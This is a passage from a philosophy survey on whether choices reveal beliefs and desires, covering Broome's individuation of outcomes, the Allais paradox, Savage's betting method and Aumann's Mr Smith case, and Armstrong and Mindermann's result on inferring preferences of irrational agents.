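Broome proposed the two limits in step 5 as remedies. His *principle of individuation* is that we should count two outcomes as different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. His *rational requirement of indifference* allows us to count outcomes as different without a justifier, but a person must then be indifferent between them.

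Suppose the alternative to buying Fiat is not a justifier. Herb then has only one outcome called "Fiat" under the principle of individuation, so his preferences run in a circle. The requirement of indifference lets him have two Fiat outcomes if he ranks them equally, but his repaired ranking puts one at the top and the other at the bottom. He is irrational either way, and Broome considers the two remedies essentially the same condition.

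For Broome, a difference is a justifier if it affects how good an outcome is. If it really is cowardly to stay at home instead of going mountaineering, Maurice has a justifier. But it can be hard to tell whether a difference is a justifier. Filipović imagines that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after turning down a trip to see them. If feeling silly is a justifier, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred of certain match-ups isn't one too, since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. If it isn't, Maurice could reasonably ask why he has to ignore something that would spoil his time at home.

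However, moderate Humeans have an answer to Herb that Filipović doesn't consider. They can criticise him for choosing bad means to his own end, because he wants a higher return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else he could have bought. Herb would escape this criticism only if he cared about the match-ups for their own sake, at the expense of his returns. That would make him much stranger, but less obviously irrational.

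### Replies to Broome

The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects step 1. In *Rational choice*, he proposes that someone's choices are rational if no series of decisions could lead her to an outcome she wouldn't have chosen directly from all the possible outcomes. Suppose a woman wants exactly one glass of wine out of all the amounts she could have, but always takes the larger of two amounts. At a party, the host offers her one glass, and will offer a second if she accepts the first. She will end up with no wine or two glasses instead of the one she wanted, so Ahmed counts her as irrational. But he argues that someone could rationally prefer apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. If she would accept any of them when all three are available, then choosing in stages can't leave her with a fruit she would have refused at the start.

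Maurice's preferences don't need repairing if Ahmed is right. But Ahmed's definition also depends on how we describe outcomes. The woman at the party could say that having one glass after refusing a second is a different and worse outcome than having one glass when nobody offers a second. We would still have to decide whether to accept this. Filipović also gives up transitivity as a universal requirement, and suggests that it applies only in some areas of life. He would then need to explain why it applies to shares but not to holidays, presumably by saying what people can sensibly care about when they choose a holiday.

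In *Rational preference* (1996), the philosopher James Dreier disputes step 4, arguing that transitivity isn't empty even if people can redescribe outcomes, because they also have preferences about choices they could never face. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and staying at home *instead of Rome*, because once mountaineering is available, he would be staying at home instead of mountaineering. But he can imagine a choice between them in which staying at home wouldn't be cowardly. His repaired ranking puts home-instead-of-Rome above Rome, and Rome above mountaineering, so he ought to say that he would stay at home. If he says he would go mountaineering, or that he never noticed the circle and doesn't care what he is turning down, his preferences are irrational.

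We could test the utilities we gave Mimi the same way. They imply that she is indifferent between coffee from the short menu and tea from the long one, because both have a utility of 1. If she told us she would much rather have the coffee, these utilities would be wrong, even though they fit every choice she made.

Mamou offers two counterexamples to Dreier. Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome, because she gets homesick in Italy if she knows she could have stayed at home. Mamou says that her choices are reasonable although she fails Dreier's test, since nothing suggests that she would rather be at home than skiing. But this seems to be the wrong question to ask her. What Mauricette needs to split is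 Rome, not home:

Rome instead of mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome instead of home

We should ask whether she prefers Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and she presumably does.

Mamou's other character, Alanis, is more of a problem. She is just like Mauricette, except that she also prefers home-instead-of-Rome to skiing, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick in Rome. So she gives the same answer as Maurice to the question about home and mountaineering, although cowardice has nothing to do with her choices. Dreier could respond by asking about every imaginary comparison, but Mamou finds it implausible that people must check so much before they can claim to be rational. It would be simpler to ask Alanis for her reasons.

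Filipović objects that Herb could pass the test too. Herb has nothing against Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well prefer it to Volkswagen. Dreier has shown that step 4 is too strong, because transitivity does rule out some sets of preferences. But the extra preferences are about choices nobody can make, so someone who sees only Herb's choices can attribute to him any such preferences that the repair requires. This is consistent with Broome's conclusion that a moderate Humean must allow "any pattern of practical preferences whatsoever", where practical preferences are those people could act on.

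The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose view Mamou also discusses, agrees that decision theory needs a limit on how outcomes can be described, but would base it on everyday psychology instead of a standard of rationality like the one in step 5. He thinks people want things because of their properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema tonight because he would enjoy it, but also wants to stay away because going would disappoint his mother. On this view, two outcomes are different if they differ in a property that the agent wants or wants to avoid, and we find out which properties those are the way we usually find out what people want.

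Mamou thinks Pettit hasn't given enough support for relying on everyday psychology. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that Pettit's principle really differs from one based on the agent's actual preferences, since the properties she cares about are her reasons for those preferences. But Pettit's approach suits interpreters better than Broome's. To accept the redescription of Sen's guest, they need to know only that he cares about being polite, not whether politeness is worth caring about.

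Mamou himself rejects step 6. He argues that when decision theorists apply a theory to someone's preferences, they assume that the outcomes already include everything she cares about. Maurice can't claim this of both the list with one way of staying at home and the list with two. His preferences are irrational if the first list is complete, but not if the second is. Decision theory can't determine which list is right, but moderate Humeans were only making a claim about preferences over a settled list. So they can accept limits on descriptions, as long as these come from a separate "theory of representation".

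Mamou admits that someone could still argue against Humeans within this separate theory. Filipović also points out that the theory couldn't exclude Herb just by requiring a complete list of what he cares about, because the match-ups would be on the list. If it excluded him for some other reason, the exclusion would depend entirely on that reason.

The philosopher Lara Buchak sorted the proposed limits into three kinds. Two outcomes could count as different when it is rational to prefer one to the other (as Broome suggests), when the agent does prefer one (which she finds in Dreier), or when they differ in a property the agent cares about (which she finds in Pettit). If we count every difference the agent cares about, we may have so many outcomes that we can't call anyone inconsistent. But counting only the differences we think people should care about may leave us with too few, and we may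 call someone inconsistent when we have missed what matters to her.

Dreier points out that Broome's principle can also give us too many distinctions between options. A preference might be rational without being one that this person has. Suppose Maurice has never thought about cowardice, and chose mountaineering over staying at home because he was muddled. We could still make his choices look consistent by saying, falsely, that he wanted to be brave.

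So Broome's argument affects judging people and interpreting them differently. It is hard to judge whether Maurice's preferences are *rational* without asking which differences are worth caring about. But to work out what his preferences *are*, we can ask what he does care about without deciding whether he should. Even then, we need more than the formal constraints, because people could satisfy them whatever they chose.

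### Regret and disappointment

A redescription can also fail because its consequences turn out to be different from what its author expected. Baccelli and Mongin show this with a famous problem from the French economist Maurice Allais. Someone has to make two choices between gambles, and for each gamble she will draw one ball from an urn containing a hundred numbered balls. The prizes are in millions of francs:

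| | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| Second choice, safer | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to take the safe gamble in the first choice, where she can be certain of a fortune, and the risky one in the second, where she will probably get nothing either way. But she can't maximise expected utility if she does this. Balls 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble she takes, so they cancel out in both choices. To prefer the safe gamble in the first choice, she needs:

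0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

To prefer the risky gamble in the second choice, she needs the opposite.

One popular solution is to count regret as part of the outcome. If ball 11 is drawn in the first choice, she has given up a certain 100 million and will bitterly regret it. In the second, she would probably have won nothing anyway. On this view, ball 11 gives her "nothing, with regret" in the first risky gamble and "nothing, without regret" in the second, so her choices are consistent.

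Baccelli and Mongin object that this explanation applies regret to only one ball. If she takes the safe gamble and draws one of the first ten balls, she should also regret missing out on 500 million. Suppose we measure regret by comparing what she gets with what the other gamble would have paid for the same ball. In both choices, the comparison is between 100 million and 500 million for balls 1 to 10, and between 100 million and 0 for ball 11. Balls 12 to 100 give her nothing to regret. So regret is the same in both choices and can't explain why she would choose differently.

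*Disappointment* works better. We can measure it by comparing what she gets with the average prize of the gamble she took:

first risky gamble: (0.10 × 500) + (0.89 × 100) = 139

second risky gamble: 0.10 × 500 = 50

If she draws ball 11, she gets 139 million less than the average prize in the first choice, but only 50 million less in the second. A strong enough dislike of disappointment would explain both her choices. But the value of a prize now depends on the other prizes in the same gamble, so balls 12 to 100 no longer cancel out. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that we can explain Allais's choices or keep the condition they break, but not both.

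The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and limit the utility function instead. For example, a theorist could count disappointment as part of the outcome and specify how much worse it gets as the prize falls further below the average. A theory like this would have definite consequences even though its outcomes include feelings. An interpreter who says someone was avoiding disappointment should likewise expect her to avoid it in other gambles.

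### Which features of a choice are irrelevant?

Economists often prevent these problems by allowing preferences only about the goods people end up with. You can prefer an apple to a banana, but as Schwarz complains, you can't care about what is left for anybody else. This would make Sen's guest inconsistent just for being polite. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* considers an even stricter rule, which he calls silly, under which preferring one thing to another just means expecting to gain more money from it. Preferences would then automatically be transitive, but they would have little to do with rational choice. Nobody could rationally pay more for insurance than they expected to get back on average, which would make the insurance business impossible.

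The economist Robert Sugden encounters the same problem in behavioural economics, which studies how people's choices differ from those in standard economic theory. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (Sugden, 2015) describes an experiment in which people chose snacks to receive a week later. They were more likely to choose an unhealthy, filling snack if they were hungry when they chose, although this had no bearing on how hungry they would be when the snack arrived. In another experiment, people chose between money and an item, and were less likely to take the money if the experimenters presented the choice as selling something they owned.

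Sugden calls features like these "irrelevant" because they have no obvious connection with a person's well-being, interests or goals. We could make the snack choices consistent by saying that a Mars bar ordered on an empty stomach is a different outcome from a Mars bar ordered after lunch, and that people want the first more. But hardly anyone would say they cared about this difference, so it is a poor explanation. The case of selling is less clear, because some people might mind parting with something they own, and for them that would be a different outcome from never getting it.

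Many behavioural economists assume that people have *latent preferences*, which they would act on if they had full information, attention and self-control, and that irrelevant features of a choice only interfere with these preferences. For example, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler imagine a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and they want its director to display the food so that the customers end up better off by their own standards.

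Sugden doubts that there is always a latent preference to find. Someone choosing between a Mars bar and an apple has to think about taste, energy, health and so on, and he pays more attention to energy when he is hungry. To find his latent preference, we would need to know how much attention he *should* pay to each feature. We can't say that he should give them all equal attention, because we would first have to decide whether being healthy and being slim are one feature or two. Defining the right amount of attention as the amount that reveals his true preference would be circular. So even if hunger is not part of what he wants, it doesn't follow that he has a latent preference for the apple.

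A further difficulty arises when experimenters and the people they study describe a task differently. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Mamou discusses, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One choice is between saving 200 people and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other is between letting 400 people die and a one-third chance that nobody will die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 will. People usually take the certain option in the first choice and the gamble in the second. But the two choices are the same if all that matters is how many people live, so psychologists usually conclude that people are inconsistent.

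Mamou points out that this conclusion assumes "saved" and "not dead" mean the same thing to the people choosing. Someone might take "200 people will be saved" to mean that *at least* 200 will be, since it leaves open what happens to the other 400. She would then have been choosing between different options from the ones the experimenter intended, and might not have been inconsistent. Her choices alone wouldn't show which reading she had, but the experimenter could find out by spelling out what happens to all 600 people in both versions, or by asking her how she understood the question.

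## Do choices by themselves settle what someone believes and wants?

Suppose everyone agrees on how to describe the camper's options, and her preferences satisfy every formal constraint. Even an onlooker who knows what she would choose in any situation might be unable to tell what she believes and wants.

Say that before the trip she would pay up to $30 to rent a raincoat. If the coat is only good for keeping off the rain, the most she will pay is the chance of rain multiplied by the value of staying dry. The onlooker can get to 30 in many ways, including these:

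0.3 × 100 = 30

0.6 × 50 = 30

Suppose we know only how much a woman would pay for a raincoat. She may think rain is unlikely but hate getting wet, or think it is likely but mind getting wet much less. If we knew either how likely she thought rain was or how much she minded getting wet, we could work out the other, but we can't work out either from the price alone. Philosophers call this the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire, as *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* notes in discussing how Frank Ramsey measured beliefs.

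### Betting on the weather

The statistician Leonard Savage used bets to separate the two, in a theory he published in 1954. Offer the camper a choice between $10 if it rains and $10 if it stays dry. The prize is the same, so she should bet on whichever she thinks is more likely. To put a number on her belief, offer her $10 if it rains or $10 if she draws a red ball from a bag of a hundred balls, and change the number of red balls until she doesn't mind which bet she has. If this happens at 30 red balls, her probability for rain is 0.3, and staying dry must be worth 100 to her. (Savage did without the bag by assuming that the possible states of the world could be divided finely enough to do the same job.)

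This works only if $10 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the sun. Compare two campers, Ada and Bea:

| | Ada | Bea |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rain | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Value of staying dry if it rains | 100 | 50 |
| Value of a dollar if it rains | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a dollar if it doesn't rain | 1 | 1.75 |

Perhaps Bea values money more in good weather because everything she wants to buy near the campsite is outdoors. A $10 bet on rain is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 to Ada and 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3 to Bea. A $10 bet on dry weather is worth 7 to each of them. They would also pay the same for the coat. Staying dry is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to Bea, and giving up $30 costs her:

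(0.6 × 0.5 × 30) + (0.4 × 1.75 × 30) = 9 + 21 = 30

Savage's method gives both women a probability of 0.3 for rain, which is right for Ada and wrong for Bea.

No other bet would distinguish Ada from Bea. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives a general recipe for making such pairs, which he credits to the economist Edi Karni. Start with any probabilities and utilities that fit someone's choices. Multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The choices of someone who maximises expected utility depend only on the relative sizes of the products of probability and utility, which the recipe leaves unchanged. We can turn Ada into Bea by multiplying the probability of rain by 2 and the probability of dry weather by 4/7.

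A new forecast wouldn't help us tell them apart either. If they agree about how reliable it is, they will revise their beliefs in matching ways and keep making the same choices.

Savage proved that only one set of probabilities fits someone's preferences if those preferences meet his conditions and we assume that each prize has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, Bea's probabilities fit as well as Ada's.

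### Mr Smith's opinion

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, now famous among decision theorists, Mr Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In Baccelli's telling, Mr Smith is a surgeon and knows the procedure, so his wife wants to know what he thinks of her chances. She asks a decision theorist to find out by offering Mr Smith bets.

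But a dollar may not be worth the same to Mr Smith if his wife dies. Baccelli considers four ways Mr Smith might react, and in all of them a dollar is worth 1 to him if she lives.

He might become more cautious if she died, so that *x* dollars would be worth only √*x* to him instead of *x*. Suppose he thinks she has an even chance of dying, and he can bet either that she dies, or that she lives and he draws the one red ball out of five, which together have a one in ten chance. When the prize is $100, he bets on the ball, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 and 0.5 × √100 = 5. When the prize is $9, he bets on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. So we can't consistently infer from his bets which outcome he thinks is more likely.

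He might instead give up worldly things and find money a burden, so that *x* dollars would be worth −*x*. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on her death, as if he thought the impossible thing was more likely.

The decision theorist would notice both reactions, because they break Savage's conditions. The cautious husband breaks the condition that the size of the prize must not affect which event someone bets on. The ascetic breaks the condition that someone who prefers a prize in general must also prefer it in each state he takes seriously.

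The other two reactions break none of Savage's conditions. If Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that nothing would matter to him, he won't care about any prize that depends on it. Savage's method would then give her death a probability of zero, even if he thinks it is as likely as not. If he would only be downhearted, and enjoy everything half as much, a $10 bet on her recovery is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to him and a $10 bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. The decision theorist would so tell Mrs Smith that her husband gives her a two-in-three chance of recovery, when he gives her one in two. She might go ahead with an operation that she would have refused if she had known his opinion, which his choices could not have revealed.

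Savage replied by redescribing the outcomes, so that "$50 and the operation has succeeded" is a different prize from "$50 and the operation has failed". Mr Smith does at least care about this difference. But Savage's method needs prizes that someone could receive in any state, so Mr Smith would have to consider receiving "$50 and the operation has succeeded" when the operation has killed his wife. Baccelli objects to these impossible options. He also objects that the reply excludes by definition every case in which something's value depends on the state, including cases that economists accept elsewhere. For example, economists who study insurance often assume that people value money differently when they are ill.

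### Choosing with borrowed beliefs

*An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler 1980) offers a better solution. As Baccelli explains it, people are asked to choose as if they had beliefs that the questioner supplies. For example, we could ask Ada and Bea to imagine a campsite where it rains on exactly half of all days. Ada would pay up to $50 for a coat there. For Bea, the coat would add 0.5 × 50 = 25 to her expected utility, and each dollar she paid would subtract (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 1.75) = 1.125, so she would pay only about $22. Once we know how much they value money and staying dry in each kind of weather, we can work out their beliefs from their real choices.

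The same questions would reveal what Mr Smith believes if he is cautious, ascetic or downhearted. If he is devastated, they wouldn't reveal his probability, but they would show that he ignores bets on his wife's death out of despair and not because he is sure she will live. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that a later version of the method, which Karni and Schmeidler devised with Vind in 1983, doesn't guarantee a single answer because it depends on an arbitrary set of supplied probabilities. Their original approach, as the paper develops it, does guarantee a single answer.

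But Bea's answers about the imaginary campsite aren't choices, because we can't give her beliefs she doesn't have and then watch what she does. Baccelli concludes that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices, which is a serious concession for anyone who wanted to build the theory on choices alone. Economists who only need predictions can avoid it by never separating beliefs from desires, since the products of the two are enough to predict most of what people do. An interpreter has to separate them, because he wants to know why Bea rented the coat.

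He could just ask her how likely she thinks rain is. Economists prefer bets because they want to find the beliefs people are ready to act on. This is a good reason to be careful about what people say, but ignoring what they say would be a mistake, as the case of Mr Smith shows. His wife would have learned more from a frank conversation than from any number of bets.

### A different scale for belief

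Ada and Bea both have beliefs that obey the laws of probability. In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (Zynda, 2000), the philosopher Lyle Zynda argues that choices don't settle even whether someone's beliefs obey these laws. The same preferences are consistent with degrees of belief that break them, provided the agent combines her beliefs and desires in a different way.

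For example, suppose we multiply each of Ada's probabilities by 9 and add 1, so that her degrees of belief run from 1 (impossible) to 10 (certain). Her degree of belief in rain is then 3.7, and her degree of belief in dry weather is 7.3. These can't be probabilities on any scale, because they add up to 11, while her certainty that one or the other will happen is only 10. But if Ada subtracts 1 from each degree of belief and divides by 9 before she weighs the outcomes of a decision, she will make exactly the same choices as before.

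This looks like a mere change of units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* examines when two such representations are different psychological models and when they differ only in notation. In Ada's case, the difference seems to be only notation. The new numbers keep her beliefs in the same order, so she is still more confident of dry weather than of rain. But no change of units could make Ada's beliefs match those of Bea, who thinks rain is more likely than not. The onlooker can leave the choice of scale to theorists, but he needs to know whether the camper expected rain.

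In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg go further and argue that theorems like Savage's can't tell us what degrees of belief and utilities are. They seem right at least about Bea. If her probability for rain were by definition whatever Savage's method assigned her, it would be 0.3, and we couldn't describe the mistake.

### Adding mistakes

All of these people do the best they can by their own standards. Real people forget things, misjudge them and act out of habit, so an interpreter also has to decide which choices reflect what someone wants and which are mistakes. The most general result about this comes from computer science, where researchers have tried to write programs that infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved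 that even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour puts no limit on what she might want. (The conference NeurIPS published their paper in 2018.)

They use three terms:

- A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation.
- A *reward function* gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, and stands for what she wants.
- A *planner* is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. It stands for everything between wanting and doing, including her reasoning, habits and biases.

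A planner p and a reward function R fit the agent's behaviour, given by its policy π, if p(R) = π. The theorem is that for any π and R, there is a planner p that makes this true.

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Then p(R) = π.

For example, suppose the camper wears her coat when it rains and leaves it in her bag when the sun shines. We could claim that she wants to get soaked, but wears a coat in the rain no matter what she wants. Nothing she does could prove us wrong. We could also start with any planner that can produce her behaviour, and there would be a reward function that makes it do so.

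Such a short proof can feel like a cheat because everyone, including the onlooker, thinks that people are not like this. The onlooker must have assumed so, because the claim fits the camper's behaviour perfectly and he can't have learned from her behaviour that it is false.

Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish this problem from two milder ones. Doubling all of someone's utilities doesn't change what she should do, so it doesn't matter that we can't detect it. And if we are unsure what a rational person wants because we have seen her in only a few situations, we can watch her in more. Here the onlooker already knows what the camper would do in every situation, so he would learn nothing from watching more.

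The problem matters most to someone who wants to help her. Suppose a friend has to act on the camper's behalf and knows only that she has some reward function. Take the reward function with the largest gap between the best and the worst he could do for her, and then reverse it, so that the worst becomes the best. Whatever he does, the amounts by which he falls short of the best under the two functions add up to the whole gap, so under one of them he falls short by at least half of it. Since both functions fit her behaviour, he can't rule out either.

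### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Perhaps the onlooker should do the same, since it is surely simpler to suppose that the camper wants to stay dry and acts sensibly than that the camper wants to get soaked and wears a coat anyway.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describe three absurd explanations that are about as simple as any explanation could be:

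| How she acts | What she wants | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| *Indifferent*: she follows her policy whatever she wants | Nothing | 0 for every action |
| *Perfectly rational*: she takes the action with the highest reward | To do exactly what she does | 1 for each action in her policy, 0 for any other |
| *Perfectly anti-rational*: she takes the action with the lowest reward | Not to do exactly what she does | −1 for each action in her policy, 0 for any other |

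The explanation that makes her perfectly rational is the recipe that made Mimi's choices of coffee and tea consistent.

These absurd explanations are nearly as simple as any explanation of the camper's behaviour can be. First, any explanation that fits her behaviour also gives us a program for her policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces that policy. So no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Second, we can build each absurd explanation by adding a few lines of code to the policy. To make her indifferent, for example, we only have to add "and she wants nothing". So the absurd explanations can't be much more complex than the policy.

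Simplicity is also a poor guide to whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. We can start with a sensible explanation of the camper's behaviour, reverse everything she wants, and assume she always does the opposite of what a sensible person with those reversed wants would do. The two reversals cancel out, so the new explanation fits her behaviour just as well and is at most a couple of minus signs longer.

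One weak point is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which a single character stood for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim their result only for "reasonable" languages, in which it takes little code to reverse a reward function or to pick the highest number from a list.

They also consider other measures of simplicity. We could count a program's running time as well as its length, but the explanation that the camper wants nothing takes no longer to run than her policy. We could require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three absurd explanations. But we could still meet that requirement by saying that the camper is indifferent on some days and wants to do exactly what she does on the others, and choosing the days so that the planner and the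 reward function are about equally complex.

### In defence of simplicity

Armstrong and Mindermann have shown that some absurd explanations are very simple. To show that preferring simple explanations would mislead an interpreter, they must also show that the sensible explanation is noticeably more complex. They only conjecture this, but they give three arguments for it.

The first is that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the amount people were willing to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of someone's behaviour would have to include the exact size of every such effect. The second is that a sensible explanation contains information that isn't in the policy, because it implies which of the person's actions are mistakes. People disagree about this both between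 and within cultures. When psychologists asked people which choices were rational in Allais's problem, some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The third is that people have looked for a simple way to infer wants from behaviour for a very long time and haven't found one.

None of these arguments is conclusive. They show that the sensible explanation is complex, but the camper's policy, which covers what she would do in every situation, is complex too. The shortest program for that policy might represent what she believes and wants and then calculate what to do. If so, the sensible explanation would be the simplest, and the absurd ones would be slightly longer because they would contain it. For example, the explanation that she wants nothing and just follows her policy would have to specify the policy, and the shortest specification would include her desire to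 stay dry.

The argument may also prove too much. A physicist could explain every event so far by saying that the universe began empty and has one law of nature, that all of these events occur. This explanation is absurd and built from the data, like those in the table, but hardly anyone concludes that physicists should stop preferring simple theories.

The simplest explanation of someone's choices does sometimes seem to reveal what they want. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor, but he gives them very little, gives only when others are watching, and never checks whether it helps. We could say he wants to help but is forgetful, uncomfortable giving in private, and bad at research. It would be simpler to say he wants people to think he cares, and many of us would believe this *because* it is simpler.

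These are good replies to the conjecture, but they don't help with the reversed explanation. Even if the shortest program for the camper's behaviour contains what she wants, another program of almost the same length contains the opposite. In physics, the second program would do no harm, because it would make the same predictions. The reversed explanation also predicts her behaviour exactly, but a friend who believed it would try to help her by hiding her coat. This is why *Bias in rationality is much worse than noise* distinguishes doubts about people's preferences from Descartes's demon and other sceptical arguments, which generally don't matter in practice.

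### Assumptions about the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an interpreter needs assumptions that he can't derive from behaviour alone, about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting roughly rationally. They call these *normative assumptions*. People often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Since the theorem applies to human interpreters as well as computers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some of these assumptions.

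They illustrate one possible assumption with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which only four tens could beat. Bob is very unlikely to have two tens in his hand, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice has to call or fold, and she calls. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his manner that he has the tens. Her wants and beliefs are opposite in the two explanations, but both lead her to call.

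We could tell them apart if we could see how Alice made her decision. If she follows a procedure that estimates her chance of winning from the cards, and calls when it is above one half, she is playing for money. If the procedure estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, she is playing for Bob. But this works only if we can tell which part of the procedure is the estimate of winning, and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled. Armstrong and Mindermann add that in real life we would watch what Alice did when she knew Bob's cards. That would be sensible, but we would be assuming that she doesn't always do the opposite of what she wants.

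Some assumptions narrow the answer without settling it. Suppose Ada rents a coat for $25 but would refuse to pay $35. If we assume that she is rational and that a dollar is worth 1 to her in any weather, the chance of rain multiplied by the value of staying dry must be between 25 and 35. If we also know from talking to her that she puts the chance of rain between 0.25 and 0.5, then staying dry is worth at least 25 / 0.5 = 50 to her and at most 35 / 0.25 = 140, which rules out the interpretation that she would rather get wet.

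False assumptions can be worse than none. A popular one is that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually choose what is best for them, and make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. In the standard version, the odds of choosing one action over another are *e* raised to the power of the difference in value between them. So if a camper wears her coat on nine rainy days out of ten, the odds are 9 to 1, and wearing the coat must be better for her by:

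ln 9 ≈ 2.2

Suppose another camper hates getting wet just as much but keeps leaving her coat in the car, so she wears it on only one rainy day in ten. The same calculation gives ln(1/9) ≈ −2.2, which implies that she likes getting wet. Watching her for another year would only make us more confident of this, because random mistakes tend to cancel out over many observations but a regular mistake looks just like a preference.

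The obvious remedy is to model the forgetfulness. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that does this for particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead, and infers the bias and the wants together. They also describe a 2019 attempt to learn the planner from behaviour, starting from noisy rationality and adjusting it to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. This method still relies on people being close to noisily rational. It would probably work for the forgetful camper, but not for someone who always did the opposite of what she wanted. It may be unreasonable to ask for more, because ordinary interpreters can't identify such a person either.

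### How plausible is a goal before anyone acts on it?

We could also make assumptions about wants. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, treats a goal as a hypothesis and uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to work out how probable it is. He applies it to physical structures in a simplified universe, but it works the same way for people:

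P(goal | behaviour) = P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal) / P(behaviour)

P(behaviour | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with this goal would behave as she did. P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before we consider her behaviour. Oesterheld calls this the goal's "intrinsic plausibility".

With some invented numbers, we can apply this to the camper who wears her raincoat in the sun. Suppose there are only three things she might want:

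| Goal | Prior | Probability that she would wear the coat | Prior × probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To wear raincoats in the sun for the love of it | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 8% |
| To try the coat out before buying one | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 84% |
| Not to wear a raincoat in the sun | 0.979 | 0.001 | 0.00098 | 8% |

A love of raincoats would explain her behaviour best, but it is so improbable to begin with that she is much more likely to be trying the coat out. It is about as likely that she has ordinary tastes and forgot to take the coat off. If she had come with the Society for Raincoat Appreciation, we might raise the prior for loving raincoats to 0.5 and lower the prior for ordinary tastes to 0.48. The probability that she loves raincoats would then be about 98%. So Bayes' theorem can explain how the same behaviour supports different conclusions about different people, while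 allowing that someone might have a very strange taste.

It also explains why we don't assume people want everything they cause. The camper flattens grass as she walks, but she would have done that on almost any route. Wanting to flatten grass would make her actual route no more likely than thousands of others, so her route is hardly any evidence that she wants to.

Oesterheld's assumption that agents are roughly rational makes the reversed explanation implausible, since a roughly rational woman who wanted to get soaked would be very unlikely to wear a coat in the rain. It also makes favouring simple explanations more likely to work. Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations were simple partly because the interpreter could choose the planner and the reward function together. If the planner has to be roughly rational, the interpreter can compare goals directly, and "to stay dry" is much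 shorter than a list of everything the camper does in every situation. Oesterheld suggests a simplicity prior of this kind, which would count against goals that fit an agent's behaviour only because someone designed them to.

But he accepts that the prior is ultimately subjective, and a goal's plausibility can't depend on simplicity alone. The woman in the earlier example crossed the road to buy bread. Defining bread would take a very long program, but a few lines of code could define a pavement with an even number of paving stones. If we judged goals only by how short their definitions were, we would have to think it more plausible that she crossed the road for the paving stones.

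## What makes a want intelligible?

If the woman who crossed the road said she wanted bread, we would understand why she crossed. If she said she wanted an even number of paving stones, we would ask what was good about that. If she answered "nothing", we would hardly be able to understand why she wanted it.

Some philosophers think that nobody can want a thing without seeing something good about it. Others, following Hume, think that explanations of what we want must stop somewhere, and that a want can be strange without being defective. If the first group is right, an interpreter can reject some claims about what a person wants without knowing anything else about that person.

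### A saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man who says that he wants a saucer of mud. When we ask what he wants it for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything. We might wonder if the mud is a symbol, or if he likes the smell, or if he just wants something to call his own. If he says no to all of this, and adds that people can want anything and he happens to want mud, Anscombe thinks he is talking nonsense. (The example became well known, and David Lewis later borrowed it.)

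The man has failed to give a *desirability characterisation*, a description of the thing he wants that shows what he finds desirable about it. In *Desirability Characterisations*, Gosling explains the idea with a farmer going to market to buy a Jersey cow. We may wonder what he wants the cow for, but once he has said that any farm like his could do with one, it would be absurd to ask why he wants something he could do with.

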